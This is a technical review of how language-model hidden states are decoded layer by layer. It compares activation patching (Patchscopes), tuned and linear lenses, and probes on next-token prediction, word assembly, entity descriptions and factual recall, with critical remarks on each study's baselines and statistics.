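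A prompt that asks the model to repeat a token can bring out a prediction because the state at a position shifts from representing the current token to representing the next one. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the state at "of" starts as the embedding of "of", and by the last layer the unembedding matrix has to be able to extract "Rome" from it. Somewhere in between, the state comes to represent "Rome" more strongly than "of". The examples in the target prompt push the later layers to output whatever token the position represents, so patching in a state from late enough in the network should produce "Rome".

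By the same reasoning, a state from an early layer should produce "of". That would correctly identify the input token but count as a miss on Precision@1. A low score can therefore mean that the state contains no prediction, or that it contains one but the input token is still stronger. Counting how often the top token is the input token would help distinguish these cases.

The prompt format could also cause misses. As printed, the prompt ends on the placeholder, with no arrow after it. If the prediction is read at that position, a model that strictly followed the pattern would produce an arrow, whatever the state contained.

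Patching could also recover the prediction without any repetition. Let $R_\ell(h, C)$ be the output of layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ when they start from the state $h$, where $C$ stands for the earlier positions that attention can read. The model's own prediction and the patched one are then

$$p = R_\ell(h_\ell,\,C_{\text{source}}),\qquad \tilde p = R_\ell(h_\ell,\,C_{\text{target}}).$$

Both runs apply the same layers to the same state, and differ only in the surrounding text and possibly the state's position. If the state at "of" already contains all the information needed from "Colosseum", the later layers may compute "Rome" from it, as long as the list of repeated tokens doesn't interfere. A high score would then show that the later layers can predict the token without the source text, but not that the state already represents "Rome".

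### Results on four models

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared three decoders on LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. The decoders were the vocabulary projection, an affine map fitted from each layer to the last, and the token-identity Patchscope. They drew 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and cut each to a random length to vary the position they read. They used 10,000 to fit the affine maps and kept 2,000 for evaluation.

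From layer 10 upward, patching did better than both alternatives in all four models. The gain reached 98% somewhere in layers 18 to 22. This is presumably a relative gain, so patching would have nearly doubled the score of a competing method there.

All three methods did badly in the first ten layers. Patching scored about the same as the projection, and the fitted map scored slightly higher than both. With 2,000 test samples, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about two points, so a slight lead at any single layer is weak evidence that one method is better.

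The layer numbers correspond to different depths, because the models differ in length:

| Model | Layers | Layer 10 as a share of depth | Layers 18 to 22 as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B and Vicuna 13B | 40 | 25% | 45–55% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 28% | 50–61% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 36% | 64–79% |

Patching thus starts to outperform the other methods roughly where the early layers end, and its largest gains come in the middle of the network or later. The abstract of *Patchscopes* lists failure in early layers among the shortcomings of older methods that the new approach can mitigate, but for next-token prediction, it doesn't do so in the earliest layers. Any evidence that patching improves early readouts has to come from other questions, such as what a name refers to.

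Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected the low scores, because the model is still bringing in context in its first layers. The equations above lead to the same expectation, because no target prompt can restore information that hadn't reached the state when it was saved.

They suggest that the fitted map did slightly better because of its training. The training probably helps because the map learns word-pair statistics. The repetition prompt works against guesses based on these statistics, because it cues the model to repeat the input token.

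They also conclude that, in most cases, states in early layers carry the prediction regardless of their context. This claim is too strong for the first ten layers, where every decoder did poorly. It is more plausible from layer 10 on, if "carry" means that the model can complete the prediction from the state without the source text.

### The baseline labelled "Tuned Lens"

In the comparison, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used least squares to fit the map labeled "Tuned Lens" to the final state. This makes it Yom Din and colleagues' regression with a constant added, not the KL-trained lens of Belrose and colleagues. The published comparison therefore doesn't show whether patching beats the KL-trained lens.

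The difference probably matters. Precision@1 depends on the output distribution, which is what the tuned lens learns to match.

The regression also had little data. States in the 13B models have 5,120 coordinates, so each output coordinate needs 5,121 coefficients from 10,000 samples, or fewer than two samples per coefficient. In the textbook case of normally distributed inputs and no regularisation, a regression with $p$ coefficients and $n$ samples has an expected squared error on new data of about

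$$\frac{n}{n-p}$$

times that of the best possible linear map. This is about 2.0 for the 13B models and 1.7 for GPT-J. For Yom Din and colleagues' fit to the largest GPT-2 it is about 1.2. Belrose and colleagues trained on some 66 million tokens, which makes the penalty negligible.

Real hidden states aren't normally distributed, and doubling the squared error doesn't halve Precision@1. But a better map would probably score higher, which would narrow patching's lead in the middle layers and widen the map's lead in the first ten. Even with more training, predicting the next token from the early layers would still be hard. On the 12-layer GPT-2, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that even a full-matrix lens trained on KL divergence diverged most from the model's output at the earliest layers.

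### What the remaining layers contribute

A Patchscope also takes much more computation than a fitted map, which skips the remaining layers. At layer 10 of LLaMA2 13B, the Patchscope runs all 30 remaining layers. A transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights and a fitted map has $d^2$, so the Patchscope takes roughly 360 times as many multiplications per state, not counting the unembedding step. The placeholder comes last in the target prompt, so no earlier position can read it, and the model has to process the rest of the prompt only once for all states.

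Fitted maps require training and storage, which patching avoids. Pettyjohn and colleagues estimate that full matrices at six points in every layer of Llama-3-405B would contain more than 200 billion weights.

Some of patching's lead must come from this extra computation, which can use information that a linear correction can't extract. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes the same limitation in the tuned lens. Yom Din and colleagues also did better than a single linear map when they replaced only GPT-2's attention with matrices and kept the feed-forward networks. Token-identity patching also keeps the later feed-forward networks, but it lets attention read a list of random tokens.

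Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether running the remaining layers is enough, in which case almost any target prompt would work. In LLaMA2 13B, they patched into a "single-token prompt", which consists only of padding tokens followed by one ordinary token, with enough padding to keep the state at its original position. This was less effective overall than patching into the repetition prompt, so the repeated pairs contribute something.

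The role of the repeated pairs is less clear. Models rarely see a long run of padding as text to read, so the later layers may handle the state badly there. Patching into ordinary, unrelated sentences would be a better control than padding. If those sentences worked as well as the repeated pairs, the benefit would come from having normal text nearby. If they did worse, the cue to repeat would itself matter.

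The choice of tokens in the list matters little. Results on LLaMA2 13B were stable across five random lists of different lengths, particularly in the upper layers. The agreement in those layers is partly due to the method, because fewer layers remain in which the target prompt can have any effect.

### Reading tokens further ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal et al.) used linear maps and patching on the 28-layer GPT-J to test whether one state also contains tokens beyond the next one. The patching experiments used four generic prompts and a learned prompt of ten embeddings. The learned prompt was trained separately for each layer so that the patched run would reproduce GPT-J's own prediction for the token after next. GPT-J's weights stayed fixed throughout, and the prompt stayed fixed after training.

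The test set had 1,000 positions in the Pile, with about 535 tokens of context on average. At some layers, the learned prompt correctly predicted GPT-J's token after next in more than 48% of cases. Accuracy for that token peaked at layer 14, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer.

Pal and colleagues break down the layer-14 results by the length of the input token. Weighting these by how common short and long tokens were gives approximate overall scores for the token after next:

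| Method | Precision@1 at layer 14 of 28 | Trained numbers per layer | Receives the true next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the final state | 25% | 17 million | No |
| Linear map to vocabulary scores | 25% | 206 million | No |
| Patching into a fixed prompt | 20% | None | Yes |
| Patching into a learned prompt | 49% | 41,000 | Yes |

The learned prompt has about 400 times fewer trained parameters than the smaller of the two linear maps, and Pal and colleagues trained it on a tenth as many tokens. It still scored almost twice as high. The gain was largest for input tokens that were long, or that were lowercase and started with a space. Pal and colleagues think a linear map may not easily reach information about how to continue after such words. For uppercase tokens without a leading space, the learned prompt scored 23.3%, lower than the linear maps' 26.3% and 29.2%, although they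 write that it did better for every type of token. These tokens made up only 2.4% of the test set, so the reversal could be chance.

The last column of the table makes the comparison between linear maps and patching less even than it looks. A linear map predicts "York" using only the state at "in". In the patched runs, Pal and colleagues add the tokens that GPT-J went on to produce, so the model reads "New" before it predicts "York", and it could often guess "York" from "New" alone. Their word-pair baseline scored 20.1%, about the same as patching into a fixed prompt, so the fixed-prompt result is not evidence that the state contains the later token.

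The learned prompt's 49% is well above this baseline, so the state must contribute something, but that might only be the identity of the current token. "In" followed by "New" is a better clue to "York" than "New" alone. In Nguyen's measurements on another model, guesses from the last two tokens matched the top prediction 36.8% of the time. The figure could be higher here because Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. A useful baseline would be to run the learned prompt with the true next token and an early-layer state, which identifies the current token but contains little else. The peak at layer 14 suggests that the state adds more than the current token's identity, which should be at least as easy to recover from earlier layers.

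The accuracy also depends heavily on how predictable the text is. The learned prompt matched the token after next 26% of the time where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time where that probability was above 90%. Long names don't seem to be the main source of the success, which Pal and colleagues had considered possible. Accuracy on names of several tokens was 44%, slightly below the average.

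In one example, the patched model generates four tokens by itself from the states of "Marty McFly from". At the last position, layers 1 and 2 give fragments unrelated to the film. Layers 3 to 12 mostly give places, such as "Oklahoma" and "Australia", the kind of word that usually follows "from". Words such as "book" and "movie" also appear at layers 6 and 7, and "Back to the" appears at layer 17. The early readouts look like guesses based on the current word, much as they do with the fitted maps.

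### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the four-model comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), which applies a token-identity Patchscope to a 3B Llama 3 model. It tests whether the intermediate result becomes readable before the answer in two-step tasks, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birthplace. The paper's Patchscope prompt repeats each token directly, without arrows, so the expected next token is the copy.

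The patched readouts mostly agreed with the vocabulary projection. On tasks where the projection showed the intermediate result emerging with or before the answer, patching did too. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* suggests that, for a correlation between tasks, intermediate results may line up better with the projection than with the patch. Patching's 2024 advantage in next-token prediction may therefore not extend to intermediate steps. The paper doesn't report Precision@1 by layer for this experiment, so the experiment can't confirm or overturn the earlier result.

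More direct successors to Future Lens use its linear maps but not its patching. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how a model chooses between "a" and "an" before producing the next word. They fitted maps on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1b from the state that predicts the article to the final state one position later, which predicts the word after the article. They trained the maps on KL divergence and restricted the matrix to rotations and reflections.

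In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions in up to about 90% of cases. The score was much lower at random positions than at positions before an article. Positions before an article are a favourable case because the model has to look ahead to choose the article. Kim and Lee also kept only examples where the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly. Their figure isn't comparable with the 49% on GPT-J, which counts only exact matches.

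They then tested whether the model uses this forecast. They had found a direction in the embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from other words, and they used the transposed matrix to map it back to the position before the article. Changing the state along that direction switched the article in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layers. This is stronger evidence than Pal and colleagues had, because it shows that information about the coming word affects the model's choice of article. Both effects are strongest in late layers, so they add little to what we know about early ones.

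Other recent work supports the narrower claim that states contain some information about later tokens. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) cites Future Lens as part of the rationale for its method, which adds mask tokens to the input so that an unmodified model proposes several future tokens at once. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies which found that how far ahead this information extends varies with the task. An accuracy figure from one model and one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of what another model's states contain.

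## Words and names assembled in the first layers

Patching recovered the next token no better than direct projection in the first ten layers of Vicuna 13B. Ghandeharioun and colleagues then patched states from these layers into the prompt from the Paris Hilton example, which elicits a description instead of a repetition. The output was fluent and specific, and it changed over the first few layers as more of the name reached the patched state.

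### One name, layer by layer

In one example, the source prompt was just the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the patched state came from its last token, "Wales".

| Layer (of 40) | Description generated by Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
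| 6 | Diana by name, with her dates, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work |

Up to layer 3, the description covers only "Wales". At layer 4 it also covers "Princess", and at layer 6, 15% of the way through the network, it covers "Diana" too. Words further from the end of the name appear at later layers. The phrase "Country in" probably comes from the target prompt, which calls Syria a "Country in the Middle East", but nothing in that prompt suggests Wales, royal titles or Diana.

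A next-token readout would miss almost all of this, because the text after the name will often begin with just a comma or "was".

The early-layer outputs differ between models. Given the layer-1 state for "Will Smith", Vicuna completed "Smith" as "Smithsonian" and described the museum complex. Given the layer-2 state, it described an apparently invented rock band called "Smithsonas", and given the layer-3 state, it described an American actor and rapper. In the 36-layer Pythia 12B, the layer-1 state produced the gun maker Smith & Wesson, and the layer-2 state already produced "American actor". That phrase is weak evidence, because the target prompt describes DiCaprio in those words and Pythia could have copied them. Vicuna's "rapper" is better evidence because the word is not in the prompt.

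The wrong guesses all continue "Smith" as if "Will" weren't there. Pythia does the same with "Alexander the Great", where the layer-1 state at "Great" makes it write "Britain". After one layer, the state still works much like the last token alone, and the model continues it as if it began a longer name. Once the state represents the full name, the model immediately writes the colon and the description.

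### Scores for 400 names

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They used states from the first ten layers and compared each generated description with Wikipedia's, using a score called RougeL. It looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words and the shared sequence has $c$, the usual form of the score is

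$$\frac{2c}{m+n}.$$

Suppose Wikipedia's description is "American actor and rapper". "American actor" shares two words with it and scores 0.67, while "American politician and rapper" shares three and scores 0.75, although it gets the main occupation wrong. A model that had learned only the format of such descriptions would therefore score well above zero, so changes from layer to layer are more informative than the scores themselves.

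For both Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B, the average score rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Scores based on single shared words and on sentence embeddings followed similar trends. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues had expected. The low scores could mean that the model fails to assemble rare names, or that the state contains the complete name but Vicuna has too little information about the entity to describe it. Making the model repeat the name instead of describing the entity would help to distinguish these explanations.

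Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that placeholder contamination causes the fall after layer 5. They also suggest that Pythia 12B scored lower than Pythia 6.9B because the larger model may be biased towards generating output at the expense of interpreting its input. They didn't test this, and the larger model may instead follow the prompt's format less well. Using the 6.9B model to describe the 12B model's states would be a useful check, because the descriptions should stay poor if the states contain less information.

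### Fusing word pieces into words

The model often has to assemble the words in a name before it can assemble the whole name. Vicuna's tokenizer splits "Hilton", so the last token of "Paris Hilton" is "ton". Vicuna described a type of pasta from the layer-1 state at that token, and Hilton Hotels from the layer-2 state. Researchers call this joining of pieces detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

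Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how models assemble tokens into words, mainly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B, using a probe, a projection and a patch. For the probe, they made non-words by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping each piece in its usual kind of position. They then classified the state at the last piece as a word or non-word by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

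The same probe reached only 61% on the second-to-last piece. If it were only detecting pieces that often occur together, it should have done better there, because the early pieces of a real word also occur together. The states therefore seem to encode that a word is complete.

Kaplan and colleagues used a projection to test which word the state represented. They artificially split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the state at the last piece with every token's input embedding. They used the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix because they were looking for the current word, not the next one. From about layer 8, the nearest embedding was usually that of the original word, and accuracy peaked at over 80% at layer 15. When they introduced a typo instead of a clean split, the match rate peaked at about 40%, so the model often recovered the intended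 word from a misspelling.

Words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues therefore inserted the last token's state at the input of a second prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", and counted a success only if the model wrote out the whole word. States from layers 5 to 7 succeeded in 64% of cases. Guessing the word from its last token alone, which a model might sometimes manage because few words end in "appiness", can't explain most of these successes. The last token is present from the start, but the success rate rose sharply only at about layers 3 and 4.

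The success rate of patched readouts fell again after layer 7. Placeholder contamination can't explain this drop, because the patch replaces the placeholder's embedding. The state may be shifting towards the next token, or its coordinates may have moved too far from those of the input.

Patching did not recover 22.6% of the multi-token words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that the model has no stored entry for them. The decoder could also be at fault, because it has to spell each word from a kind of vector it never received as input in training.

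### What attention and the feed-forward networks do

Kaplan and colleagues also found that in 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and up to 90% less after that. One-token words attended less to the token before them at first, and more later. The model seems to take in information from the first token of a word early and then mostly stop attending to it.

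The feed-forward networks then appear to supply the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues projected each network's output onto the input embeddings and found that it often matched the whole word a few layers before the hidden state did. For words split into pieces, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", they then removed the matching outputs, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The hidden state matched the whole word 18% of the time after the removal, down from 85%, while removing random outputs had almost no effect.

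The method itself causes much of that fall, because the hidden state is a sum of layer outputs, and removing the ones that point towards a word makes the sum point towards it less. A second test avoids this by scoring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and had the model complete "The capital of [country] is". It was right 88% of the time with the split names, 74% after they removed random feed-forward outputs, and 41% after they removed the ones that matched the country's name. This is good evidence that the model uses the assembled word.

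Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, locate the joining more precisely, placing the detokenization of English words at layer 1 in Llama2-7B. They use activation patching in its older role, to find which components matter, with carefully matched pairs of inputs. Attention carries a signal specific to the earlier pieces into the last piece, through the pieces in between if necessary, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. A probe on early-layer states could detect whether the joining had succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

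Layer 1 is well before layers 5 to 7, where Kaplan and colleagues recovered most words from the same model. The two results are compatible if the pieces combine immediately but the combined representation takes a few more layers to reach a form that the model can use as input.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating vectors inside attention, took 1 to 5 layers. Models that add a learned vector for each position to the embeddings took 5 to 10. GPT-2 adds such vectors, while the Llama, Vicuna and Pythia models use rotary encoding. Early-layer results on GPT-2 may therefore overstate how many layers newer models take to assemble a word.

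### What happens to the original tokens

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found with linear probes that a last state representing a whole word loses information about the word's individual tokens. For each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained probes on 428,000 tokens of general text to predict the token at the state's own position, the next token, or one of the three before it. They then tested the probes on the subjects of factual prompts and on multi-token words from Wikipedia (about 5,000 and 81,000 examples, respectively, for Llama-2-7b).

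At the last token of a multi-token name or word, the probes quickly became worse at identifying both the current token and the ones before it. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the early layers would remove the information the probes need to identify "Star" and "Wars". Accuracy did not fall as much at the first and middle tokens of names, and it declined gradually in general text. At single-token subjects, the probes could still identify the previous token almost perfectly. The loss therefore seems to occur when several tokens are joined, rather than at names in general.

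Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, but linear probes can't show that the information is gone. Kaplan and colleagues patched states in the same Llama-2 model, and in most cases it wrote out every piece of the word, so the pieces can't have been lost. A simple explanation for both results is that the state stores which word it is, and later layers look up the spelling from that. A linear probe trained on general text would then fail because it reads "Star" from the same direction in every state.

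Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the effect to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. They score a sequence by the average drop in the probes' probabilities between layers 1 and 9. Drops for tokens before the sequence lower its score. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b, it produced about 900 sequences, of which 5% were multi-token words or named entities. Llama-3 splits fewer words because its vocabulary is four times larger. Its list also includes phrases such as "gold medalists".

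The lists also missed more than 98% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. So the drop is clear on average, but it is a poor test of whether the model has assembled a particular word.

### From a name to what the model knows about it

A state can identify Diana without containing facts about her life. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how such information builds up in the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. For about 1,200 factual prompts per model, they projected the state at the last token of the subject onto the vocabulary. Their measure, the attributes rate, is the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words.

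At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 and GPT-J, compared with 4.1% and 11.5% respectively for the average of a subject's starting embeddings. Geva and colleagues call this build-up of attributes subject enrichment.

Because the projection is unreliable in early layers, part of the rise could come from a better readout rather than a richer state. Geva and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the projection works better. However, these observations provide little evidence about the layers in between.

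Their intervention is more convincing. They cancelled the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers, then read the state at layer 40. Cancelling early feed-forward outputs lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%. Both readings come from layer 40, so a readout that improves with depth can't explain the difference.

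Attention matters surprisingly little here, given that only attention can bring the rest of a name to its last token. One possible reason is that attention in the layers after the cancelled ones can still retrieve information from the earlier tokens.

The roles of feed-forward networks and attention also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention. Early layers may well add facts to a name in language models generally, but the claim that feed-forward networks add most of them is safe only for models like GPT-2 and GPT-J.

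### Stages by depth

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, fit these processes into a general account of what happens at each depth. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and propose four overlapping stages:

| Stage | Where | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combines nearby tokens into words and names |
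| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Builds up information about them from context |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turns this information into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Suppresses unwanted candidates and adjusts confidence |

Part of the evidence comes from deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted or moved, which was catastrophic. That exception is weak evidence for detokenization in particular, because deleting the first layer would spoil the input to every later layer whether or not the model assembles words there. Lad and colleagues themselves regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, especially in Pythia, where the first feed-forward network receives only the current token.

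Attention gives more direct evidence. Early layers put more of their attention on the previous five tokens than later layers do. In the 32-layer Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues identified a single attention head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token. The last token attends most strongly to the first. This pattern is missing when the four tokens don't form a word.

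They also applied the vocabulary projection at every layer and found very little progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the network. The projection might have missed predictions represented in other coordinates. But the patched descriptions, which come from the same range of depths, show that the model does a lot there that has little to do with choosing the next token.

### The identity of the input

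A next-token readout can also miss a name because it is applied at the wrong token. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) compares prompts that ask for the same fact about different entities, such as the capitals of France and Japan. It patches a state from one prompt into the other, either at the entity or at the final token, where the model produces its answer. In early and middle layers, patching the entity's state transferred its identity in 90 to 100% of the 83 cases, while patching the final token's state did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, patching the final token's state succeeded in 88 to 97% of cases, and patching the entity's state in 2 to 4%.

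Patching succeeds at the very first layers, as expected, because replacing the starting embedding of a one-token name is the same as typing a different name. The more informative result is that the effect of patching the final token stays near zero into the middle layers. Until then, even a good decoder can recover almost no information about the entity from the final token, where the model will answer.

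Kaplan and colleagues provide the most practical evidence that an early state can stand for a whole word. They gave Llama2-7B new single-token entries for words that its tokenizer splits. For each word, they took the state from the earliest layer at which patching recovered the word, and mapped that state to the coordinates of the embedding matrix. They restricted the map to rotations and reflections, and fitted it only on words that already had a token. They then trained a small correction on 20 million tokens while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

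On English Wikipedia text, the expanded model, with new entries built from early-layer states, predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Accuracy was 47.3% when the new entries were instead averages of the embeddings of each word's pieces. The gap between the two methods was much larger on Arabic Wikipedia, where accuracy was 53.2% with early-layer states and 21.1% with averages. The averaged entries had the same extra training, so the advantage must come from what the early layers had done with the pieces.

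Patching therefore finds the identity of the input in these layers, as far as the model has worked it out from the tokens that have reached the state. That identity is provisional, so "Wales" can be a country at layer 3 and part of a person's name at layer 6. It sometimes overlaps with a likely next word, as when "Smith" leads to "& Wesson". Kaplan and colleagues needed two maps for their new words, one to the embedding matrix and another to the unembedding matrix, because the model uses different vectors to read a word and to predict it.

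## Extracting facts about a name from its early state

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared patching with probes in their GPT-J experiment, where each target prompt asked for one fact. For example, they patched the state at "States", from a text that mentions the United States, into the position of "x" in "The largest city in x". They counted the readout as correct if "New York City" appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

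The probe was a logistic regression, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and picks the one with the highest score. Unlike patching, it can only output answers that appear among its training labels.

### Patching and probing on GPT-J

The facts come from a dataset in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). Each fact links a subject ("United States") to an object ("New York City") through a relation ("largest city"). Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, produced within 20 tokens of an ordinary prompt, and dropped relations with fewer than 15 examples. That left 12 relations and 1,453 datapoints. For each fact, they used five short Wikipedia excerpts as source texts, so the subject appeared in running text. They trained a separate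 probe for each relation and layer, with three-fold cross-validation.

Averaged over all source layers, patching was significantly more accurate on six relations and significantly less accurate on one. On the other five there was no significant difference. These are four of the 12, with standard deviations across layers:

| Relation | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| CEO of a company | 5.0 ± 2.6% | 47.8 ± 13.9% |
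| Country a food comes from | 5.1 ± 3.7% | 63.8 ± 11.3% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 ± 3.7% | 91.9 ± 1.7% |
| Category of an object | 65.6 ± 10.5% | 54.8 ± 11.3% |

Patching consistently did better than the probe in early layers and at least as well in middle layers. The probe did better almost only in late layers. But for next-token prediction, patching had no advantage in the first ten layers. The difference makes sense, because information about the whole name reaches its last token within a few layers, and the layers after the patch can then look up the city.

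Accuracy fell at late source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this is because the state shifts towards predicting the next token, which is rarely "New York City" in an ordinary sentence about the United States. The fact may still be present but harder for the model to use. The method could also cause some of the decline, because late states only match the coordinates of late target layers, and patching there leaves few layers to compute an answer.

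The significance tests treat each layer as a separate observation, although neighbouring layers hold nearly the same state, so the very small p-values exaggerate the certainty. (The description of the tests mentions a 40-layer model, apparently by mistake, since the printed p-values fit about 28 layers.) The 43-point gap on CEOs depends on how the two methods were scored, but not on the significance test.

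### Twenty-eight tries against one

For each source layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the state into every target layer and counted a success if any of the 28 outputs contained the answer. The probe gave only one answer. Suppose each patch had a 3% chance of mentioning the right answer by luck. With 28 independent tries, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-0.97^{28}\approx 0.57.$$

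Real tries are correlated, because patching the same state into neighbouring layers tends to produce similar text. The true effect is therefore smaller. But the chance per try may be well above 3% when there are few possible answers. Most substances are solid, liquid or gas, and 20 tokens about a substance can easily include one of those words. The patched score for phase also hardly varied across source layers, as one would expect if many of the hits came from the prompt rather than the state.

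Luck can't explain the result on CEOs, since no realistic number of tries would produce the right person for half of the companies. The probe does badly here because few companies share a CEO, so the correct name is usually missing from its training labels and the probe can't output it, whatever the state contains. In additional results, the probe scored zero at every layer for capital cities, largest cities and people's fathers, while patching scored 62%, 68% and 25%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the zeros to a lack of training examples, but unique answers would produce the same zeros with any number of examples. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information was missing or nonlinear, although patching's open vocabulary is an advantage for a user.

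The probes also had little training data. Six of the 12 relations had fewer than 40 datapoints, so each fold had fewer than 27 for training a classifier with 4,096 input coordinates. Many different weightings would fit so few examples perfectly, and most would fail on new examples.

The selection of facts also favoured patching, because it included only facts that GPT-J produced correctly when the target prompt contained the subject's name instead of "x". For a one-token name, taking the state after layer 1 and patching it in at the same layer is almost the same as typing the name, so GPT-J should answer correctly even if the state contains no facts yet. High accuracy at the earliest layers is therefore good evidence that the state identifies the subject, but not that it contains the fact.

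### One affine map for one relation

Hernandez and colleagues replace the remaining layers with an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, built for a single relation. They compute the map from eight subjects and test it on others, so memorisation can't explain correct answers. If the map works on new subjects, their states must already contain information that the same linear step can turn into the answer.

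Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J continues with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the state at "Davis" after some layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final state at "the", from which the model predicts the next word. The function $F$ includes everything the later layers do, and is far from linear. Near one particular subject $s_0$, though, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+W(s-s_0)=Ws+b,\qquad W=\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_0},\quad b=F(s_0)-Ws_0.$$

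They compute $W$ and $b$ for each of the eight subjects, with the other seven in the prompt as worked examples, and average the results. The Jacobian lens later averaged the same kind of derivative over general text instead of examples of a single relation.

This matrix turns out to be too weak. When Hernandez and colleagues compared pairs of subjects, the final state changed about 2.5 times as much as $W$ predicted for sports and 4.2 times as much for capital cities. They attribute this to normalisation, which prevents changes in a state's length from passing through. They correct it with a single number for the whole model:

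$$\text{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b,$$

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. For GPT-J they chose $\beta=2.25$.

They score the map by its faithfulness, the share of subjects for which its top token matches the model's. This is Precision@1 for one kind of prompt, and it checks only the first token of the answer. Across 47 relations, average faithfulness was 59% at the chosen $\beta$ and 43% at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0$ the map no longer depends on the subject, so it gives the same answer for every subject, which matched GPT-J's answer in 17% of cases.

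The map agreed with the model for most subjects in 48% of the relations. It was right for about 93% of superlatives ("large" to "largest"), 84 to 87% of capital cities, depending on the wording, and 41 to 46% of occupations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) also found linear maps highly effective for changes in word form. But no linear method in Hernandez and colleagues' comparison got above 6% on company CEOs, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

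Patching reached 47.8% on CEOs in the same model. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since the patch had 28 tries of 20 tokens each, while the map had only one token. The rest suggests that GPT-J finds a company's CEO through nonlinear steps in its later layers, which still run after a patch but cannot be reproduced by a matrix. Hernandez and colleagues propose that the set of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

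The map also did much worse when applied to the subject's starting embedding, so the layers in between must add information the map needs, or at least put it in a form the map can use. A regression fitted to the same eight subjects did worse too. Eight pairs of vectors provide little information about a matrix with almost 17 million entries, whereas each derivative supplies a complete matrix.

### Where the maps work, and what they extract

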